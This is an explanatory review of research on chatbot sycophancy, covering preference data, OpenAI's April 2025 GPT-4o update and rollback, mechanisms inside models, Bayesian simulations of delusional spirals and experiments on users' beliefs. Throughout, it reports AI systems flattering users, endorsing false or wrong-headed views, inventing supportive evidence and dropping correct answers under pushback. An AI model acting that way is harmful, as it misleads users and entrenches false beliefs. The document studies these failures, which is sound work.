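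Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim deserved support. They used an AI grader to examine three collections of human comparisons: the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots; and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. Excluding ties, the more validating response won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic data and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

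Much of that validation was deserved. When a user's factual claim was valid, Anthropic's raters and Chatbot Arena voters both favoured validation by more than 14 points. The three datasets differ most where the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The Chatbot Arena figure is worrying because this category includes quarrels with sisters and partners.

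Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn to supply it. They add that a dataset full of deserved agreement could still teach a model to agree when agreement isn't deserved. They didn't train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how sycophantic each would make a chatbot.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, which might partly explain why datasets differ. Someone with a misconception will tend to prefer a response that shares it, while an independent rater is less likely to hold the same false belief. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and rating instructions.

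Using an AI judge instead of human raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading criteria for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." They trained a small Llama model against each set of criteria, and again against criteria that emphasised the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under the original criteria, 36.9% under the opposite ones, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and values chosen at random pushed the rate in either direction, but the gap between the original and opposite criteria had widened steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

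### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations.

The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

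A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the message, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. In its shorter account of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it was more cautious, saying that any of the changes may have played a part.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the new training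 had rewarded the model for winning.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

This episode is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the model's role. The same people were using the same app, and within a week ChatGPT became much more sycophantic and then less so. Their personalities and mental health can't have changed and changed back that quickly. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a developer can make a chatbot more sycophantic for a huge number of users at once. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data, because OpenAI introduced and withdrew several changes together.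 One of them involved memory, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases, so memory may account for some of the difference.

We can learn much less about delusions from the episode. The update was fully in place for only a few days, and Allan Brooks's spiral began after the rollback, so the version that OpenAI restored as "more balanced" was evidently still sycophantic enough for such a spiral. OpenAI's two accounts also contain no measurements of what users came to believe. The A/B test was closer to a proper experiment than the public release, because it compared two models over the same period, but OpenAI tracked only ratings, preferences and usage. If it had also asked both groups how confident they were in some of the ideas they discussed, it might have learned whether the more sycophantic model entrenched those ideas.

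### Agreement without raters

Even base models, which have not been trained on human ratings, may agree with a user's stated view. They predict how a text will continue, and in ordinary writing, when someone says "I think the answer is B", the answer probably is B. Leaning towards B is therefore a reasonable use of the evidence.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models and later training stages. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim about the answer, and measured how far the claim shifted the model's probabilities. They didn't just count changed answers, because a model may keep its answer either because it gives the claim little weight or because it already gave that answer a very high probability. Every base model shifted towards the claim. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to someone the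 prompt described as unreliable, and the fully trained versions ranked sources in the same order. This kind of deference evidently comes from pretraining.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that models without instruction tuning often agree with users. Three such models chose a user's wrong answer between 51% and 91% of the time, compared with 38% to 78% for four tuned ones. But the untuned models had less knowledge, so many of their answers may have been guesses that any hint could change.

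Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected after the model had answered. Base models mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", as one would expect from a program that continues a text coherently. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have given up the low-confidence answers much more readily.

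However, this doesn't show that RLHF is responsible. Some of the versions that gave in had only been through supervised fine-tuning and had not yet been trained on comparisons. Learning to follow instructions may be enough to explain why they gave in, because it teaches a model to do what the user wants, and a user who objects seems to want a different answer. Other researchers disagree about when the tendency to give in develops. Yao and colleagues cite work by Blank and colleagues in which it grew mainly during preference training, and work by Genadi and colleagues in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time. The models Yao and colleagues tested were also all small by current standards.

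When Brooks questioned his discovery, ChatGPT defended it. A chatbot that simply gave in to objections would have dropped the discovery at once. The defence looks more like deference to claims already in the prompt.

Chatbots may also become agreeable by imitating human politeness. People who want to seem kind soften bad news and avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write kindly may learn to do the same. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer in style while preserving their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, without any ratings or reward model.

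The warm models gave wrong answers more often on tests of general knowledge, medicine and resistance to conspiracy theories, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the warm models' additional errors.

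It is less clear that the models learned the connection between warmth and agreement from human writing. All five had already been trained as assistants, and raters may have rewarded kindness and agreement together at that stage. Ibrahim and colleagues mention both possibilities. Repeating the experiment on base models would help separate them. Either way, a developer who only wants a friendlier chatbot may get a more sycophantic one. OpenAI said the April update was meant to improve ChatGPT's personality, so the same effect could have contributed to that update's sycophancy.

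### Where a user's opinion overrides knowledge

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each refining the result of the one before. Researchers can estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Wang and colleagues used this technique to follow a Llama model as it answered multiple-choice questions, with and without a user's wrong opinion. In the early layers, the model favoured no answer in either case. Without the opinion, it began to favour the correct answer in the middle and later layers. With the opinion, it moved towards the user's answer instead, which was dominant by about layer 19 of 32.

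Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. They found that when the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so it was not settling on the truth and then hiding it to please the user.

The researchers also tried to show that these internal changes cause the agreement. They copied the model's internal state at one layer from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement fell by 36%. The reverse swap made the model choose the wrong answer even though the prompt contained no opinion. But the layer they used was Llama's last, so the swap came close to copying the answer itself and is weak evidence about where the agreement begins.

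The seven models that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with an opinion about 14 percentage points more often when it was worded as "I believe" rather than "they believe". Claiming to be an expert rather than a beginner changed agreement by less than four points in six of the models and by about seven in the other. If the models treated an opinion purely as evidence, the speaker's expertise should have mattered more than the pronoun, so their agreement looks more like politeness. This seems to conflict with the finding by Yao and colleagues that models give more weight to a professor. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues measured small shifts in probability and compared the professor with someone who was nearly always wrong.

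Sycophancy may not be a single trait inside a model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany two kinds of sycophancy: accepting a false claim, and endorsing an opinion after first staying neutral. In Google's Gemma the two patterns were very similar, and adjusting either one changed both behaviours, but in Llama they were largely separate. A developer who trained Llama to stop accepting false claims might therefore find that it still endorsed its users' opinions.

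## How can agreement make even a careful reasoner certain of something false?

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a chatbot that agrees with everything could mislead even a user who never makes a mistake in weighing evidence. They built a mathematical model of a conversation, ran it thousands of times, and found that the chatbot could. Their paper is the main theoretical support for the claim that sycophancy causes delusional spirals.

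### One round of the conversation

The user in the model wants to settle a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. They are safe, but she starts at 50%. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
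2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, which are like news headlines pointing one way or the other.
3. The chatbot gives her a report of one of the facts, which may be false.
4. The user updates her belief.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot's reply in a given round is sycophantic, meaning chosen to increase the reasoner's confidence as much as possible in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise, the chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. It has no fixed view to promote, so if she changes her mind in the next round, its sycophantic replies will support the opposite view.

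The facts are weak evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user reached 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, their threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

They tried two kinds of chatbot and two kinds of user. A factual bot can only choose which of two facts to report, while an inventing bot makes up a report if neither fact suits the user's opinion. An unsuspecting user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic, but not how often.

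### How the odds add up

Chandra and colleagues present most of their results as charts. The calculations below are not in their paper, but they follow from its settings and explain much of what the charts show.

A report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies an unsuspecting user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. A report of safety divides those odds by 1.5. Opposite reports cancel out, so only the difference between the two totals matters. If she starts at even odds and hears twelve more reports of danger than of safety, her odds rise to about 130 to 1, which makes her 99.2% sure. Eleven more would leave her at 98.9%, short of the threshold.

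An impartial bot reports danger 40% of the time. Over 100 rounds the user hears, on average, twenty more reports of safety than of danger, so she nearly always learns the truth. Fewer than 1% of these conversations end in a catastrophic spiral, and those that do are due to chance.

A factual bot that is always sycophantic is better at finding support for the false view. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot needs only one of its two facts to suggest danger. Both suggest safety 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so it can truthfully report danger the other 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, it reports danger only if both facts suggest it, which happens 16% of the time. At 50% confidence she states each opinion equally often, so she hears of danger in 40% of rounds, the same rate as with an impartial bot.

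The mix of reports she hears changes with her belief. If she is 90% sure of the danger, she nearly always says so, and 59% of the reports she hears support her. Once she is more than about 71% sure, she hears more reports of danger than of safety, and on average she drifts further towards the falsehood. A little bad luck can take her past that point, because hearing three more reports of danger than of safety moves her from 50% to 77%. About 15% of conversations with this bot end in a catastrophic spiral, even though every report in them is true.

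The break-even point depends on how sycophantic the bot is and whether it can invent:

| Sycophancy rate π | Inventing bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

"None" means that the user drifts towards the truth on average, however sure she is of the falsehood. This happens when π is below about 0.42 for a factual bot and below about 0.17 for an inventing bot. Spirals can still happen at these rates because a sycophantic bot makes an unlucky run of reports more likely to continue.

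### Unsuspecting users

With the inventing bot, the rate of catastrophic spirals rose from near zero at π = 0 to 50% at π = 1. At π = 1 the user hears support for whatever she says, so the truth has no influence on the conversation, and she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) re-ran the model with conversations half as long and found spirals in 44.5% of them at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

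The factual bot caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial one, again even at π = 0.1. Stopping a chatbot from inventing things therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Philosophers of science had already found something similar in a model of the tobacco industry, which publicised real research that suited it. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated a propagandist who shares only genuine findings that favour the worse of two theories. In many simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while policy makers who updated rationally became nearly certain of the falsehood. Unlike the propagandist, who promotes a fixed conclusion, the sycophantic bot supports whichever view the user expresses, so it also makes some users certain of the truth.

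An inventing bot might do harm simply by making things up. To separate this from the effect of agreement, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of what the user has said. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic inventing bot at every value of π above zero. When π is 1, its reports are no better than coin flips, and by the arithmetic above about 23% of its conversations reach the threshold, compared with 50% for the sycophantic bot. Random invention can deprive the user of evidence, but at worst half of the reports she hears will be false. Her belief in the falsehood never makes the bot more likely to support it, so there is no break-even point beyond which most reports do.

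### Users who suspect flattery

The informed user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her estimate during the conversation. On average her estimates track the true rate. If the inventing bot is very sycophantic, she works out that it is unreliable and ignores most of what it reports. Her belief that vaccines are safe stays near 50%, so she avoids the delusion but doesn't learn the truth.

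Suspicion made spirals rare. The trade news site PPC Land notes that the charts for informed users go up to 1.5%, while those for unsuspecting users go up to 60%. But with the inventing bot, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common from 0.6 upwards, because constant flattery is easy to notice.

The factual bot misled informed users more often than the inventing bot did, and its rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of true facts. Another possible reason is that the factual bot's reports are still evidence. If a user knows that an inventing bot always agrees with her, its agreement isn't evidence, and she should leave her odds unchanged. If she knows that a factual bot always picks the fact she would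 prefer, a supportive report should still multiply her odds by 1.31, because the bot can find a supportive fact 84% of the time if she is right and 64% if she is wrong. An unwelcome report should count for much more, dividing her odds by 2.25, because it means that neither fact supported her view. She therefore can't ignore this bot altogether, and if she is unsure of π, she may give its supportive reports too much weight.

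The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title is somewhat misleading for the unsuspecting user. Her arithmetic is perfect, but she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and her assumptions about the source are right, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This mathematical limit applies to the informed user, whose assumptions are right. The much higher rates in the other charts, up to 50%, therefore depend on misplaced trust.

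In Konigsberg's version, spirals were even rarer among informed users, at less than 0.2% for any value of π. But he ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations with informed users per setting, so he would have seen at most two or three spirals in each, too few to detect a small increase.

Konigsberg also had each user talk to a friend afterwards, and argues that suspicion protects the user but not the people around her. When the user had talked to an inventing bot at π = 1, the friend ended up less confident of the truth than a friend of someone who had used an impartial bot, by 11.4 percentage points if the user was unsuspecting and 9.8 if she was informed. He calls this contagion, but his measure doesn't distinguish between passing on a falsehood and having no truth to pass on. About half of the unsuspecting users had become certain of the falsehood and the rest of the truth, so their friends'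 beliefs roughly balanced out. The informed users were still near 50% and had little to tell their friends either way. The two averages are therefore close, even though only the unsuspecting users convinced any friends of the falsehood.

### Certainty without progress

A chatbot can have this effect without looking for the most flattering fact. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a chatbot that takes the user's hypothesis as true and produces an example of what one would then expect to see. The user assumes the example comes from the world and updates on it by Bayes' rule.

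When a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis a user states, the average belief across a population of users does not change. Let p(h) be the probability a user gives to a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability of seeing an example d if h is true. She states a hypothesis h* with probability p(h*), and the chatbot then produces d with probability p(d | h*). Her overall chance of seeing d is therefore the sum of p(d | h*) × p(h*) over all the hypotheses she might state. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in h after seeing d is p(d | h) × p(h) divided by that same sum. To find her average new belief, we multiply the new belief each example would give her by the chance of seeing that example, then add up the results. The chance of seeing d cancels the divisor, leaving p(d | h) × p(h) for each example. Over all possible examples, these add up to p(h), the belief she started with.

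For example, suppose 100 users are each 70% sure of hypothesis A and 30% sure of its rival B, and that the evidence is as weak as in the vaccine model. Seventy of them state A, and 42 of those receive an example that favours A. So do 12 of the 30 who state B. These 54 users become 77.8% sure of A, while the other 46 fall to 60.9%, so the average is still 70%.

Each user's belief, however, keeps changing. A user who sticks with A keeps receiving examples generated from A and becomes steadily more certain of it. After enough rounds, about 70 of the 100 users are nearly certain of A and about 30 are nearly certain of B. If A is true, the group as a whole is no closer to the truth, though every user now feels sure. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world, and all 100 users would converge on the truth.

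The users would have no reason for suspicion in these conversations, because each example appears exactly as often as they would predict from their own beliefs. But a bot that supports the user in every round, as Chandra and colleagues' inventing bot does at π = 1, soon becomes noticeable. Batista and Griffiths then tested their prediction on people trying to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers.

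### How realistic are the assumptions?

Chandra and colleagues reduce belief to one yes-or-no question, so a user who becomes certain at random still has an even chance of being right. Batista and Griffiths's derivation covers any number of hypotheses, and the chance of being wrong rises with that number. If a user becomes certain at random of one of twenty equally plausible explanations, and only one is correct, she has a 95% chance of being wrong.

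The 50% starting point is reasonable for someone who is unsure about vaccines, but too high for someone who wonders whether she has broken modern encryption. If she starts at 1% and states opinions in proportion to her beliefs, she will claim to have broken it in about one message in a hundred, and a sycophantic chatbot will nearly always agree that she hasn't. In Batista and Griffiths's version, she has only a 1% chance of becoming certain that she has. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher initial belief in the truth lowers the overall rate of spirals, though the pattern across conditions stays the same.

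But people don't choose topics this way. Allan Brooks kept returning to his theory while he still doubted it, because it would have been extraordinary if true. If the user who starts at 1% brings up her discovery in every message, and the chatbot always invents support for it, she reaches 99% after 23 messages. With a factual bot and evidence of the same strength, she needs about 82 on average. In this respect, the danger may be greater than in the model. The model also leaves out chatbots that suggest ideas of their own, as ChatGPT did when it moved Brooks on from number theory to cryptography.

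The user in the model learns only from the chatbot. If she also got one honest report from elsewhere for every reply from the fully sycophantic factual bot, and gave both the same weight, her break-even point would rise from 71% to 92%. With two honest reports per reply, there would be no break-even point, and she would drift towards the truth from any starting point. With a fully sycophantic inventing bot, she would need five honest reports per reply for this to happen. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. Isolation may therefore cause much of the harm in a spiral, since it removes the evidence that would otherwise outweigh the chatbot's.

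Other people are a safeguard only if they are better informed. Four of Brooks's friends were enthusiastic about his screenshots. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a network of people who talk both to sycophantic chatbots and to one another. Left alone, the network stays stuck in the false belief, but it escapes when a few well-connected "teachers" gradually learn the truth and influence everyone else. These teachers ignore social pressure by design, so the result shows that such people could help, but not that a user in a spiral will know any.

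In the model, the user also treats every report as new evidence, which is reasonable because the chatbot looks up new facts in each round. But much of a long real chat is praise or the same argument reworded, and an ideal reasoner would count that argument only once. If Brooks's confidence rose each time ChatGPT cited the same code as proof, he was counting the same evidence again, and the model doesn't explain why a person would do that.

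### A cause in a model and its size in life

Chandra and colleagues conclude that sycophancy plays a causal role in delusional spiralling. Within the simulation this is certain, because they changed only π. But they also chose the fixed settings, including the strength of the evidence, which they describe as arbitrary but plausible. If each fact had favoured the correct answer by 51% to 49%, a user would have needed 115 net reports to reach 99%, and no conversation of 100 rounds could have produced a catastrophic spiral. If the split had been 80% to 20%, four net reports would have been enough. These choices affect the size of the effect much more than its direction.

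The sycophancy rate is just as hard to match to a real chatbot. According to PPC Land, Chandra and colleagues take a rough guide of 50% to 70% from tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. With an inventing bot, a π of 0.58 would put the break-even point at about 57% confidence, while a π of 0.147 would give no break-even point. Neither figure measures π, which is how often a chatbot gives the reply that will most strengthen the user's current opinion.

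Weatherall and colleagues suggest a reasonable standard for this kind of work. They call their simulation a "how-potentially" model, realistic enough to explore a process that could really occur. They also had ample historical evidence that the tobacco industry had used the strategy. For chatbots, the corresponding evidence has to come from experiments and chat logs, and it may not match the simulations. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved choices away from people's initial leanings on average, apparently because its advice also carried useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect.

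Real people may be more vulnerable than an ideal Bayesian in some ways and less in others. Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on human robustness, because if a perfect reasoner can spiral, real people must be at least as vulnerable. This doesn't follow, since the unsuspecting ideal user responds fully to every report from a source she wrongly trusts. A stubborn person who ignores most of what a chatbot tells him reasons less well than she does but is safer, and so is someone who gets bored after ten messages. The paper quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the scale of the problem: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." But the paper's model can't be used to estimate what percentage of real users will spiral.

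The model weakens the common assumption that people who spiral must be irrational or already ill. Spirals can arise without either when someone misplaces their trust in a biased source. The model isn't evidence that any particular person spiralled this way.

### The bot or the loop?

The chatbot in the model has the same sycophancy rate in round 100 as in round 1, and it doesn't need to remember earlier rounds. Only the user changes. As she grows more confident in the false view, she states it more often and so receives more support for it.

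The loop can form only if the bot is sycophantic and the user's stated opinions depend on what she believes. If π is 0, her opinions have no effect on what she hears. If she stated each opinion half the time, whatever she believed, even a fully sycophantic factual bot would report danger in 40% of rounds, the same rate as an impartial one. Her confidence would then be no more likely to spiral than with the impartial bot.

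*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models this dependence on both the chatbot and the user. In its equations, the strength of the loop is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's responsiveness to flattery. The user's own scepticism pulls her belief back towards balance, and the belief runs away only if the product is above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, an echo of 2 and a responsiveness of 0.4 give 0.8, and her belief settles down. If her responsiveness rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2 and her belief spirals. Halving either number would prevent the spiral, but the paper assumes that the two multiply and does not test it.

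The chatbot's sycophancy may also change over time. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. In that case, testing the chatbot in a fresh conversation would underestimate how sycophantic it later becomes.

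## Do agreeable chatbots change beliefs and decisions in experiments?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ in how agreeable they are and measured the effect on their opinions. Random assignment means these experiments can show that a chatbot caused a change, which psychiatric records cannot. The results seem to conflict. Some agreeable chatbots made people more sure of themselves, but in the broadest study of decisions, an ordinary, flattering chatbot moved people away from what they had been inclined to do.

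### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to test their prediction that a chatbot that bases its examples on the user's guess makes the user more confident but no more correct. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. They told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their guess, rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100, and received three more numbers. There were three rounds of guessing. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but 2, 4, 6 also suggests narrower rules, such as "going up by two". A reply of 8, 10, 12 would fit that guess, while 2, 8, 14 would show the participant that it was wrong.

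| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version praised the players' thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of its players found the rule.

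The difference in discovery between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is large and very unlikely to be chance. The other differences in discovery are much less certain. Players given confirming examples did not find the rule significantly less often than those given contradicting ones, though the two groups' confidence moved in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. It didn't differ significantly from the confirming version in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths conclude that these two versions were equivalent, but their equivalence test allowed a gap of 11.9 percentage points in discovery, twice the ordinary chatbot's success rate.

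Dropout also differed between groups, with about 16% of the random-examples group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, perhaps because some players gave up when nothing fitted. This can't explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, about 25% of the group would still have found it.

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points. Most of the difference arose because confidence fell in the other groups when the numbers contradicted people's guesses, so the ordinary chatbot mainly kept people from doubting guesses they should have doubted. People might also have done much the same on their own. Nobody played without a chatbot, and in psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 version of the puzzle, players who made up their own test numbers overwhelmingly chose ones that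 fitted their guess.

### Political opinions and personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with the default model, one with a version told to validate their views, and one with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

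The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the reverse. People who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, and that the specially instructed versions shifted attitudes only some of the time. The experiments are good evidence that someone could build a chatbot that entrenches political opinions, but not that the standard models of 2025 did so in a short chat.

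The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts that favoured the user's side, while others only told users that their views made sense. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, and validation for people's enjoyment. Participants also judged the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In this respect they resembled the unsuspecting user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

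Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

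People who read the approving reply rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. The effect on people's judgements was about the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human.

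These are large effects for such brief contact, but the comparison chatbot told people they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the one-point gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their conduct, rather than flattery raising it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Those questions differ from how right people feel, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for much of the gap. A user may still lose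 something important if a friend would have told her she was wrong and the chatbot does not.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes closer to everyday advice. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that social scientists often study. Participants divided money with a stranger, chose between savings and shares, estimated a tax bill or put a price on a carbon offset, usually with real money at stake. After reading a problem, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the ordinary one had instructions meant to imitate products like ChatGPT.

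The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way they were already leaning. Even so, it moved their choices in the other direction. Without a chat, people who leaned opposite ways made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and the two sides had moved by roughly equal amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was significant in only ten of them, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, the gap widened in one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

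The share of supporting considerations rose to 77% with the more sycophantic version. After talking to it, people's choices were about as far apart as if they had not chatted at all. The extra agreement did have the effect critics fear, but only enough to cancel the influence of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot worked this way because even a flattering reply contains information. Someone might be leaning towards sending a stranger little of her $3. The chatbot might call this sensible and give two reasons for it, then mention that whatever she sends will probably double on the way. If she had overlooked the doubling, that point could matter more than the two reasons she already had. Consistent with this account, people's errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat. Extra thinking time is a poor alternative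 explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. People also didn't seem to be rebelling against the flattery, because more flattery did not push them further from their leaning.

Before seeing the results, 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields forecast the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82% predicted that it would drive choices further apart. On the slightly different measure used for the forecasts, the gap instead narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations. Only six experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. Although 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, the experts wrongly assumed that its sycophancy would determine what people did.

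Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about 65% of these models, and the more agreeable version was more sycophantic than all of them. Still, every one of the 54 raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, so it can't detect whether a model becomes more agreeable later in a conversation.

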